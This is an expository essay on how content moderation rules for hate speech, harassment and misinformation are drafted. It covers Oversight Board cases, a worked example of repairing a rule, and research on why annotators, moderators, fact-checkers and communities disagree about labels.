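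The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) shows how the target's status can determine whether a post must be removed as bullying. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video, apparently AI-generated, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The councillor reported the video as bullying, but the Board found that the bullying policy did not require Meta to remove it, because she is an elected official. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes another case, in which the Board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim campaigner and belonged to a viral series of similar posts.

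Harassment is particularly hard to judge from single messages. Suppose a woman receives the text "Are you home yet?" It is considerate if her sister sends it after a late train, and frightening if it is the thirtieth message from a man she has asked to leave her alone. Berezin and colleagues point out that most toxicity detectors label each text in isolation. A detector that does this has to give both messages the same label.

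Platforms can respond to repetition by counting each account's violations. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a widely followed Instagram account that Meta disabled for repeated violations over a year, including visual threats against a journalist. Counting works here because individual posts already broke the rules. It does not help when each message is harmless by itself, or when hundreds of strangers each send someone one unpleasant message.

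These difficulties come more from missing information than from inadequate definitions. A rule could easily forbid sending repeated messages after being asked to stop, but a moderator who sees only one message cannot apply it. Judged examples would not help that moderator either, unless both the examples and the new case included the message history.

### Misinformation

Definitions of misinformation combine up to three conditions: the claim is false, it misleads people, and someone intends to deceive. A claim often meets some of these conditions but not others.

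Sometimes it is easy to establish that a post is false but still unclear what to do about it. The councillor's video gave a false impression of her views, but Oversight Board members disagreed about how the misinformation policy should treat it. The majority wanted a "High Risk AI" label and would not have removed the video as misinformation. One minority preferred a milder label, and another thought the potential harm justified removal.

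A true statement can mislead more people than a false one. If 95,000 of a town's 100,000 people are vaccinated against a disease that kills 1 in 1,000 vaccinated people and 1 in 100 unvaccinated people, 95 vaccinated people and 50 unvaccinated people will die. The sentence "Most of the people who died were vaccinated" is true, even though the vaccine cut each vaccinated person's risk of dying by 90 percent. A rule against false claims would allow the sentence, while a rule against misleading claims might cover it, depending on what a moderator thinks readers would conclude.

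The gap can be large. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in *Science* (2024) that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook discouraged vaccination far more than the misinformation fact-checkers had flagged. Much of the unflagged content came from mainstream news outlets, including accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination. Few people would want a platform to remove accurate news because some readers draw the wrong conclusion.

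Many researchers use "disinformation" for falsehoods that people spread deliberately. A rule that requires intent spares people who make honest mistakes, but moderators can rarely establish intent. A false story may also start with a liar and reach most of its audience through people who believe it, so the same text can meet the intent requirement when first posted but not when others share it.

Specialists disagree about intent too. Sacha Altay and colleagues surveyed 150 academic experts for *A Survey of Expert Views on Misinformation* (2023). The experts generally defined misinformation as false and misleading information, but they disagreed about how much intent matters and what exactly counts. The questions were about the term in general, so the results don't show how often the same experts would agree about particular posts.

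Evidence can also change a claim's status. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable. Later that month Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing continuing investigations. Nobody had proved the claim, but experts had become less willing to call a laboratory origin false. The letter discussed only an accidental release, however, and a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having manufactured it. A rule that banned "claims that health authorities reject" could have kept the same wording throughout, but moderators would have had to keep checking which claims it covered.

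### Repairing a one-sentence rule

Suppose a small forum adopts the following hate speech rule:

*Remove any post that contains a slur for people of a particular race, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status.*

The moderators test their rule on four posts. In the first, a user calls a stranger an ethnic slur. In the second, a witness quotes that slur to condemn it. In the third, a drag performer's caption includes the phrase "faggy martyr", as in a real post that Meta removed and later restored, according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). The fourth says "Refugees rape our women" and contains no slur. The moderators want to remove the insult and the claim about refugees but keep the witness's post and the performer's. Their rule removes all three posts that contain slurs and allows the claim about refugees, so it gets three of the four wrong.

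Their first repair adds an exception for authors who condemn the slur or apply it to themselves. This protects the witness and the performer, but hostile users can exploit it by writing that nobody should call a group by a certain slur, even though its members have earned it. The exception is also too narrow to cover the Ecuadorian commenter who called a friend "my cholo", or a Facebook video from India that the Oversight Board considered alongside that comment. The video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur.

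The second repair extends the ban to any post that contains an accusation of serious crime against one of these groups. The rule now covers the claim about refugees, but it also covers a journalist's post that quotes the claim to refute it, because the exception applies only to slurs.

| Post | First draft | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur aimed at a stranger | Remove | Remove | Remove |
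| Slur quoted to condemn it | Remove (wrong) | Allow | Allow |
| Performer's reclaimed slur | Remove (wrong) | Allow | Allow |
| "Refugees rape our women" | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Remove |
| Insult disguised as condemnation | Remove | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) |
| Journalist refuting the claim about refugees | Allow | Allow | Remove (wrong) |

The repairs were worth making because the final rule handles all four original posts correctly. The moderators could also fix the journalist's case by extending the exception to accusations. But "wrong" in the table means only that the result differs from what these moderators wanted. Someone who thinks nobody should ever print a slur would say the first draft treated the witness correctly.

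The rule still allows "Arabs out of France", which accuses nobody of a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that slogan with "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which says roughly the same thing less abrasively. If the moderators revise the rule again to ban the slogan, they face a harder choice about whether to allow the other version because it is more polite.

Meta's policy already contains more careful versions of these repairs, and the councillor's video still divided the Oversight Board. The policy bans allegations that refugees are sexual predators, but it exempts attacks on less than half of a group. The speaker in the video says "they" without specifying how many refugees that means. Most of the Board took it to mean refugees as a whole, while Meta took it to mean some of them. A minority thought the video was directed at the politician's supposed views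 and was therefore not hate speech. None of these readings depends on a situation the drafters failed to foresee, so this is not a case of open texture.

### What longer rules cost and provide

Platforms have been revising their rules for years. The change log for Meta's old hate speech policy lists 25 dated versions between May 2018 and February 2024, roughly one every three months. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts the words in four platforms' content policies, which cover subjects such as nudity and self-harm as well as hate speech.

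| Platform | Total words | Detailed rules | Reasons | Descriptions of labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Detailed rules make up about four-fifths of Meta's total. At 250 words a minute, the whole policy would take about an hour and three-quarters to read, and a moderator has to remember which part applies to each post. Bluesky's total is probably an underestimate, because the company does not publish the rules its human moderators use. Majumdar and colleagues instead counted rules from Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

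A longer policy is not necessarily more complete. Paolo Carozza of the Oversight Board told the Washington Examiner that nobody can write a rule that covers every way people use a word (*Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*).

Defenders of long rules can reply that rules serve purposes besides accuracy. When rules are published, people can find out in advance what they may post and can cite the rules if they appeal. According to the older Meta page, the company notifies users when it removes a post, explains the relevant rule and offers another review. Length matters less here because a user who appeals needs to read only the rule that Meta cites. The drag performer told the Oversight Board that the disputed word was a reclaimed term and a self-description. Because Meta's policy has a written exception for such uses, the performer could argue that Meta had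 broken its own rule, rather than only that the decision was unfair.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on how platforms apply and disclose their rules. In April 2026 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for "repeated errors" in applying the exception for reclaimed slurs. When Meta left the fake video up, the councillor and another user both appealed, but no human reviewed either appeal. Users also get little notice from instructions they cannot see. The Intercept's list of permitted speech included "Gays are freaks", an example from Meta's internal materials, while the public policy mentions only "abnormality".

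## What disagreement between annotators shows

A simple way to test a written definition is to show it to one group of people but not another, then compare how well the members of each group agree. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They collected German tweets from early 2016 about Europe's refugee crisis and asked 56 internet users to judge 20 of them. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive they found it. The researchers randomly assigned 25 participants to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 used their own judgment.

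Agreement was very low in both groups. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The researchers had labelled their full collection of 541 tweets themselves, and their alpha was only a little higher, at 0.38, even though they knew several published definitions.

Twitter's definition did change how many tweets people wanted banned. Participants who saw it voted to ban 33 percent of the tweets, compared with 18 percent among those who didn't, although they called slightly fewer tweets hate speech. Their answers on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether to ban it differed in only 18 of 500 cases. The definition's wording probably explains much of this, because it began "You may not promote violence against or directly attack", so anyone who decided that a tweet fitted it had just read that the tweet was forbidden.

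With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in agreement. The definition also fit the tweets poorly. It listed race, national origin and religion but not refugee status, and it did not explain what a direct attack is. It would barely help annotators judge "the refugees will live off our money", which Ross and colleagues mention as an unclear case.

Agreement in recent projects is often higher but varies widely. In *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of posts in African languages, kappa ranges from 0.46 to 0.81. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an overall kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts from several countries into hateful, offensive and neutral. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), annotators following supplied definitions reached 0.74 on their initial sorting of posts for the Persian dataset. These figures come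 from different texts and slightly different coefficients, so they don't show that definitions have improved since 2016.

### Four reasons annotators disagree

A coefficient measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They point out that problems that look the same in the finished labels often need different remedies. Researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently, but four matter most for anyone writing a rule.

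| Cause | Evidence for it | Effect of a better definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Annotators get obvious cases wrong or contradict their own earlier labels | Small, unless the old one was confusing |
| Ambiguous texts | Annotators agree more once they know the speaker or see the conversation | Small, though a rule can say what to assume when context is missing |
| Gaps in the instructions | Annotators can name the question that the instructions left open | Large |
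| Differing values | Careful annotators still split, and their labels follow their beliefs | Labels may converge, but opinions need not |

Mistakes are fairly common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. A project that collects each label only once cannot detect this inconsistency.

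Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not. They checked for mistakes unusually carefully, hiding 450 clear cases among the comments and repeating 96 comments in later sessions. Every annotator got at least 95 percent of the clear cases right, and annotators gave repeated comments the same label 93 percent of the time. The three annotators still disagreed on 34 percent of all comments.

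A rough calculation shows that random slips can't account for most of those splits. Suppose every comment has a correct label and each annotator gets it wrong with probability *e*, independently each time. An annotator who sees a comment twice then contradicts the earlier label with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The observed rate is 0.066, so *e* is about 0.034. The chance that three such annotators don't all agree is 1 − (1 − *e*)³ − *e*³, or about 10 percent. That leaves most of the 34 percent unexplained, although slips may be more frequent on difficult comments than this calculation assumes.

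Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that annotators had different thresholds for calling something sexist. One Moroccan annotator labeled 33 percent of comments sexist and another labeled 55 percent. The hidden clear cases would not reveal such a difference, because annotators would label them the same way despite their different thresholds. The Persian annotators may have differed in a similar way when they rated severity. They chose the same level only 62 percent of the time, but their agreement was 0.82 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

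Ambiguous texts cause disagreement even when the rule is clear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which nobody can classify without knowing who wrote it. More context often helps, but it doesn't always settle what a comment means. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators Reddit comments within their original conversations and asked them to describe what each comment implied. When the researchers re-examined apparent disagreements, they found many reflected defensible alternative readings.

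Gaps in the instructions are easiest to find in a pilot. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) began with a pilot of 500 hateful posts, on which annotators disagreed substantially. They had trouble telling stereotypes from misinformation, and harsh criticism from dehumanising language. After discussing these cases, the researchers wrote fuller guidelines with decision rules. A one-sentence rule can settle whether a false generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype or as misinformation, because the choice matters little as long as annotators make it consistently. The threshold for dehumanising language is harder to settle with a written rule, because people may disagree about how harsh criticism can be before it denies someone's humanity.

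### How beliefs and experience affect labels

To show that values cause disagreement, researchers need to know something about the annotators' values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swear words.

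People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that scores on the scale account for about a third of the variation in participants' average ratings. Those who believed more strongly that hate speech harms its targets rated the posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Race made less difference. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated it 3.59.

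Sap and colleagues found that conservatives and people with higher racist belief scores were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Moving everyone to the same threshold would not remove this disagreement, because participants differed in how they ranked the posts and not just in how strict they were overall. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

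Annotators' experiences, as well as their beliefs, affect how they rate comments. In a 2021 study by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments. That figure exaggerates everyday disagreement because the researchers deliberately included many comments that people were likely to dispute.

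Kumar and colleagues then estimated how various traits changed the odds that someone would call a comment toxic, holding the other measured traits constant. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, and identifying as LGBTQ+ by 1.64. If a straight participant had a 30 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participant would have about a 41 percent chance. People who had witnessed toxic content aimed at others were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had grown used to it. Gender made no significant difference.

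Two recent studies have reanalysed these ratings and reached partly conflicting conclusions. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined samples from Kumar's data and three other datasets with a model that accounts for some annotators being stricter and some comments being worse. Broad traits such as age and gender mostly did not predict ratings by themselves, although some still mattered in combination with each other or with particular kinds of wording. In all three samples from Kumar's data, the traits that did predict ratings by themselves were whether the annotator was willing to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are close to the toxicity question itself, and including them may have hidden some effects of identity, since an annotator's background could influence all three answers.

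Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that gender and race helped to explain polarised ratings in four datasets, including Kumar's and Sap's. They compared disagreement within each group with disagreement within random groups of the same size. This can detect a group that is stricter about some comments and more lenient about others, even if its average rating is typical. For some comments, they found that no grouping of the available annotators accounted for all the polarisation. Five or six ratings per comment are often too few to tell whether a split follows a social division, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that up to 20 would be enough.

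Even where annotators' personal traits matter, they may explain little of the overall variation in ratings. In *PluriHarms* (2026), which studies how harmful people consider various prompts, traits explained about 2 percent of the variation, or 7 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. This is compatible with the much larger figure from Sap and colleagues, because their correlations compare people's average ratings of the same few posts, while the *PluriHarms* figures also count the large differences between prompts. A drafter can therefore expect people with different beliefs to agree about many texts and disagree sharply about a few.

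Outsiders are more lenient than members of the targeted group in some cases and stricter in others. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), they rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

Whether such differences are a problem depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive approach, while a platform that wants a model to enforce its policy needs the prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues argue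 that most projects had chosen neither, so their labels were useless as a survey of opinion and unreliable as applications of a rule.

They demonstrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups and giving each group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
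| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, as one might expect from the experiment on refugee tweets. Annotators given the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, which suggests they filled its gaps with their own views. Detailed guidelines increased agreement greatly, which is strong evidence that people can apply a written rule for hate speech consistently.

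The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is weaker evidence that definitions alone are enough. They recommend that guidelines include explanations and illustrative examples, so long guidelines may succeed partly because they supply judged cases. The experiment also had only 20 annotators in each group, and they may have been more willing to study the guidelines when labelling 200 posts than a moderator would be after thousands.

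A prescriptive project should treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure, but it may also come from carelessness, and you can't tell which from the labels alone.

### Moderators and fact-checkers

Moderators' experience with many cases and knowledge of their community's rules might increase agreement, but the evidence is limited. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites an earlier study in which the kappa was only 0.46 for comments judged by two expert moderators.

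In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderators' actual decisions on a much larger scale, using 4.3 million actions over five years from 24 subreddits, the separately run communities on Reddit. About one in seven cases were disputed, meaning that at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same post or comment, such as removing and approving it. Trolling, hate speech and harassment made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while disputes about formatting were rare.

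Many of these disputes had little to do with values, because Alipour and colleagues counted automated moderators too. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". They report that bots took part in 46 percent of disputed cases, but also that 87 percent of the sequences of conflicting actions began with a bot and ended with a human. In most of those sequences, a person restored something the bot had removed. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but on either one, a large share of the disputes involved automation.

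Human moderators who overruled a colleague had on average 51 more days of experience than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues take this to mean that experts correct less experienced moderators. It could also reflect seniority, since newer moderators may hesitate to overrule a more experienced one who is wrong.

The one-in-seven figure can't be compared with a disagreement rate among annotators. Most annotation projects have several people judge every text independently, but a subreddit may have only one moderator look at a comment, and the case then counts as undisputed. The sample also consists mainly of political and controversial communities that had chosen to publish their logs. The figure shows that trained people regularly reverse each other in practice, but not how often they would disagree if they all judged the same posts.

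People also disagree about when unpleasant behaviour becomes harassment. The Pew Research Center's *Crossing the Line* (2018) gave American adults a story about David, who argues with a friend about politics in private messages. The friend forwards the conversation to others, it becomes public, and strangers send David unkind messages and eventually threats. Nearly nine in ten respondents said that David experienced harassment at some point, but only about half thought it had begun when the friend forwarded the conversation. A rule against threats would therefore have wide support, but anyone writing a rule for the earlier events would have to side with some respondents against others.

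Respondents in Kumar and colleagues' study also agreed more readily that a comment was toxic than on what made it toxic. They could describe a toxic comment as an insult, a threat, sexual harassment, profanity or an attack on someone's identity, and could choose more than one description. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose identical descriptions only 0.4 percent of the time. The median kappa for these choices was 0.10. On a platform with separate policies on harassment and hate speech, reviewers can likewise agree that a post should be removed but cite different rules to the user.

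Professional fact-checkers agree less when they grade claims more finely. Chloe Lim compared ratings by PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018). The two organisations examined few of the same statements, and kappa for those was 0.52. They agreed more on plain truths and falsehoods than on statements in the middle of the scale. In *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (2023), Sian Lee and colleagues looked at 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one with conflicting verdicts after adjusting for minor differences in rating.

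Fact-checkers can evidently sort the claims they choose to check into broadly true and broadly false, but they have more difficulty deciding how misleading a partly accurate statement is. These studies compare organisations that each have their own rating system and priorities, so they don't test whether checkers would agree more if they all followed the same detailed instructions.

### When agreement is misleading

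High agreement does not prove that a rule captures the category it names. A rule to mark every post over 100 characters as hateful would produce almost perfect agreement. Agreement also depends on which texts are chosen. *AfriHate* attributes some of its highest agreement scores partly to how the researchers selected posts before annotation, and Röttger and colleagues note that people given clear examples of hateful and harmless posts can reach high agreement with minimal guidance.

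The high agreement under Röttger's detailed guidelines could mean that annotators were persuaded by the guidelines or only that they obeyed them. The results can't distinguish between these because nobody in the experiment both applied the guidelines and gave a personal opinion. Obedience may be enough for a platform. It is also some evidence that the rule is clear, since people can't obey a rule consistently unless they understand it in roughly the same way. But it isn't evidence that the rule matches what the annotators, or anyone else, think hate speech is.

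Annotators may also agree because they share a background and fill the rule's gaps in the same way. A project can check this by giving the guidelines to a group with a different background. It can also ask annotators to record which guideline they applied to each text, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two people remove the same post under different clauses, their agreement is weaker evidence that either clause is clear.

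Low agreement is also easy to misread. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports an average kappa of 0.25 for identifying scams, half the figure for sorting posts as hateful, offensive or neutral. This probably doesn't mean that scams are more contested than hate speech. Annotators may have lacked the information to recognise a scam, or scams may have been rare, which tends to lower kappa.

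Low agreement also doesn't show that a better definition would fail. A team that had tried only Röttger's short definition would have measured a kappa of 0.15 and might have concluded that hate speech was too subjective for rules. To make a good case that differing values cause the disagreement, researchers need annotators who handle clear examples reliably, see the relevant context and understand the instructions, but still disagree in ways that correlate with their beliefs. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked reliability but didn't measure beliefs, while Sap and colleagues measured beliefs but asked participants for opinions instead of giving them a rule to apply.

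Most datasets can't support such a test. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half report no demographic information about their annotators. Many also combine the annotators' labels by majority vote. If a project publishes only the winning label, nobody else can check whether the outvoted annotator was careless, noticed something the others missed, or disagreed about what people should be allowed to say.

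## How the categories vary between communities and over time

Annotators may disagree about a post because they learned different standards in different communities. On Reddit's r/politics forum in 2016 and 2017, for example, moderators tended to remove comments containing "do you speak english", because users wrote it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Someone who had read only a rule such as "Be civil" could not have guessed that the phrase would lead to removal. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained models on past removals from dozens of forums. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase scored 0.94 as a sign of removal on r/politics and 0.59 on average.

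A community can keep a standard such as civility stable without writing it down. Its moderators see the same situations repeatedly and get used to handling them in a certain way. Regular users notice which comments disappear, and some of those users later become moderators. For them, the rule "Be civil" is a reminder of a standard they already know.

Outsiders can't work out a community's standard from its vocabulary either. In *A Web of Hate*, Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017) compared the banned forum r/FatPeopleHate with r/loseit, a weight-loss support forum. Of the 15 most characteristic words in each forum, 13 were the same, including "food", "diet" and "body".

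Members' behavior can also be a misleading guide to a community's norms. In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (2026), language models had to infer an invented community's norm, which was to include a certain symbol. One model's description of the norm also required another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which members used only out of habit. Models copied fewer of these habits when they used information about what the community punished, but they still copied some.

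### Shared and local norms on Reddit

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) tried to map unwritten standards. They collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict which other subreddits would have removed it. Three annotators read samples of the comments and named the norms they seemed to break.

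| Where the norm applied | Norms found | Examples of what moderators removed |
|---|---:|---|
| Nearly everywhere (at least 96 of 100 classifiers) | 8 | Racist or homophobic abuse, personal attacks, criticism of moderators |
| In some groups of subreddits | 21 | Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, comments that only say thanks |
| In one subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories on r/askscience |

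The subreddits agreed about the crudest hate speech but not about milder forms. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants emerged as a violation only in a group of three subreddits that share videos and pictures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits explicitly permit content, such as vulgar or sexualised comments, that breaks even the widely shared norms.

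Many of the norms were unwritten. On r/AskReddit, for example, moderators removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it. The annotators examined 100 topics in the removed comments and could not name the norm behind 32 of them. Outsiders may be unable to recognize a community's standard, but missing context or classifier errors could also explain this result.

The classifiers were rough substitutes for moderators. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of removals they caught with the share of their flags that were right, was 0.71. Half of the test comments were removals, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. The study is therefore better evidence of broad patterns than of how any one subreddit would treat a particular comment. It also describes Reddit around the 2016 US election, when views about Donald Trump were among the eight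 things that moderators removed nearly everywhere.

Kim and colleagues tested newer models on this data. They measured how often a model ranks a removed comment above one that stayed up, so guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on a subreddit's own removals scored 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the same kind of model trained on removals from 60 subreddits together. This suggests that individual subreddits have their own standards, which a model can learn from examples. ChatGPT scored 0.72 when it was given only the subreddit's name and 0.63 when it was also given the official rules.

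The official rules helped ChatGPT in some subreddits, such as r/fantasyfootball, but it still did much worse there than a model trained on past removals. Kim and colleagues probably collected the rules years after the removals, so ChatGPT may have read rules that the moderators were not applying at the time. Subreddit rules are often brief, and moderators don't usually write them to train strangers. The result shows that the posted rules conveyed the standard poorly, but it leaves open whether other written rules could convey it.

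### The same posts in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate or non-hate. Five people from each country labelled each post after reviewing definitions and examples, and the majority view became that country's label. The resulting dataset, CREHate, shows how much people in different countries differ even with the same guidance.

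The majority label was the same in all five countries for 56.2 percent of the posts, and in four of the five for another 25.5 percent. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7 percent of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 percent. One commenter complained that Malays' "holier than thou" attitude was "kinda sickening". The Australian and British majorities called this hate, but the majority in Singapore, where many Malays live, did not.

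The 56 percent figure overstates the differences between countries, because any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts. To estimate how often, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and drew random panels from the 25 people who had labelled each post. Pairs of these panels agreed on about 81 percent of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average. By this comparison, nationality adds about two percentage points of disagreement on average, but seven for Singapore and South Africa. That gap may not be entirely cultural, since the researchers recruited Singaporeans through a different crowdsourcing service.

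Annotators also disagreed within each country. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States, so no country's annotators came close to applying a single standard. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts that had divided the countries and identified sarcasm as the most common reason. Even with a separate definition of hate speech for each country, annotators would still have to judge whether a post was sarcastic.

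Judgments about harassment also vary between countries, more for some acts than for others. Sarita Schoenebeck and colleagues surveyed nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries for *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (2023). People in every country considered it harmful to share someone's sexual photos without consent. Ratings of insults and rumours varied more, and people in other countries rated them as more harmful than Americans did, especially to a family's reputation. The survey asked how harmful these acts were, not whether they counted as harassment, but differences in perceived harm matter for any rule that covers only "severe" harassment.

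### When members of the affected group disagree

One remedy is to let the people a slur targets decide when its use is hateful. This works best if they mostly agree, and Chance and colleagues tested whether they do in their *IYKYK* study. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. The 21 annotators all belonged to communities that had reclaimed the word they were judging, and six to nine of them labelled the posts for each word.

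Annotators said whether each use was derogatory and whether it was reclaimed, either to express pride or as camaraderie between members. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each question.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
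|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Agreement was low on every question. All the annotators for a word chose the same kind of reclamation for only 3 to 7 percent of posts, and their shared choice was almost always "neither".

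Annotators tended to give people more freedom to use slurs that target their own group. The published counts show that they wanted to report 24 percent of n-word posts if the author was Black and 54 percent if not. The corresponding figures were 29 and 56 percent for the f-word, and 41 and 56 percent for the b-word. But annotators disagreed about which posts by group members should be allowed.

Alpha can be low even when every annotator consistently follows a clear rule, because the rules may differ. If half the annotators reported every use of the n-word by an outsider and the other half reported none, alpha would be slightly negative. The study doesn't establish whether its annotators split this way.

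Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the annotators, whose answers suggest some reasons for the disagreement. A trans interviewee, though part of the LGBTQIA+ community, did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim. Others described the b-word as more openly patriarchal in some other countries than in the United States, where people also use it flippantly. Annotators also sometimes interpreted the same post differently. One took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

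If members disagree this much, the verdict may depend on which members a platform asks. Suppose 60 percent of a group would allow a post and 40 percent would report it. A randomly chosen panel of three would vote to report it about 35 percent of the time, and a panel of nine about 27 percent. A larger panel would match the majority's view more reliably, but it would still overrule the minority. Platforms also often can't tell whether an author belongs to the group. Chance and colleagues oppose systems that try to predict this, because such systems support surveillance.

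The study is too small and unusual to show how much these groups disagree in general. Its participants came through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, had no training and saw only the text of each post. More context might have brought their answers closer together. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the results don't show that outsiders would do as well. Members may notice a meaning that an outsider would miss, so it makes sense to consult them even if they can't agree on how to label a post.

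### How categories change

A correct verdict can become outdated. Chance and colleagues describe how American businesses have put the b-word in brand names, while the n-word remains taboo. The f-word seemed acceptable in much mainstream entertainment in the early 2000s, but people began to reconsider it in the mid-2010s. Examples labelled in 2004 could therefore mislead a moderator today, even if the labels accurately recorded what people thought then.

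Some categories have also widened. A 1960 Webster's dictionary defined aggression as "an unprovoked attack or invasion", but the concept can now include asking people where they are from. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) mention this and similar expansions of abuse, bullying and prejudice in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They studied whether people widen a category when clear instances become rarer.

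In the first experiment, students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then started calling some dots blue that they had rejected before. The same thing happened when the researchers told participants to be consistent and offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants became stricter about what counted as blue.

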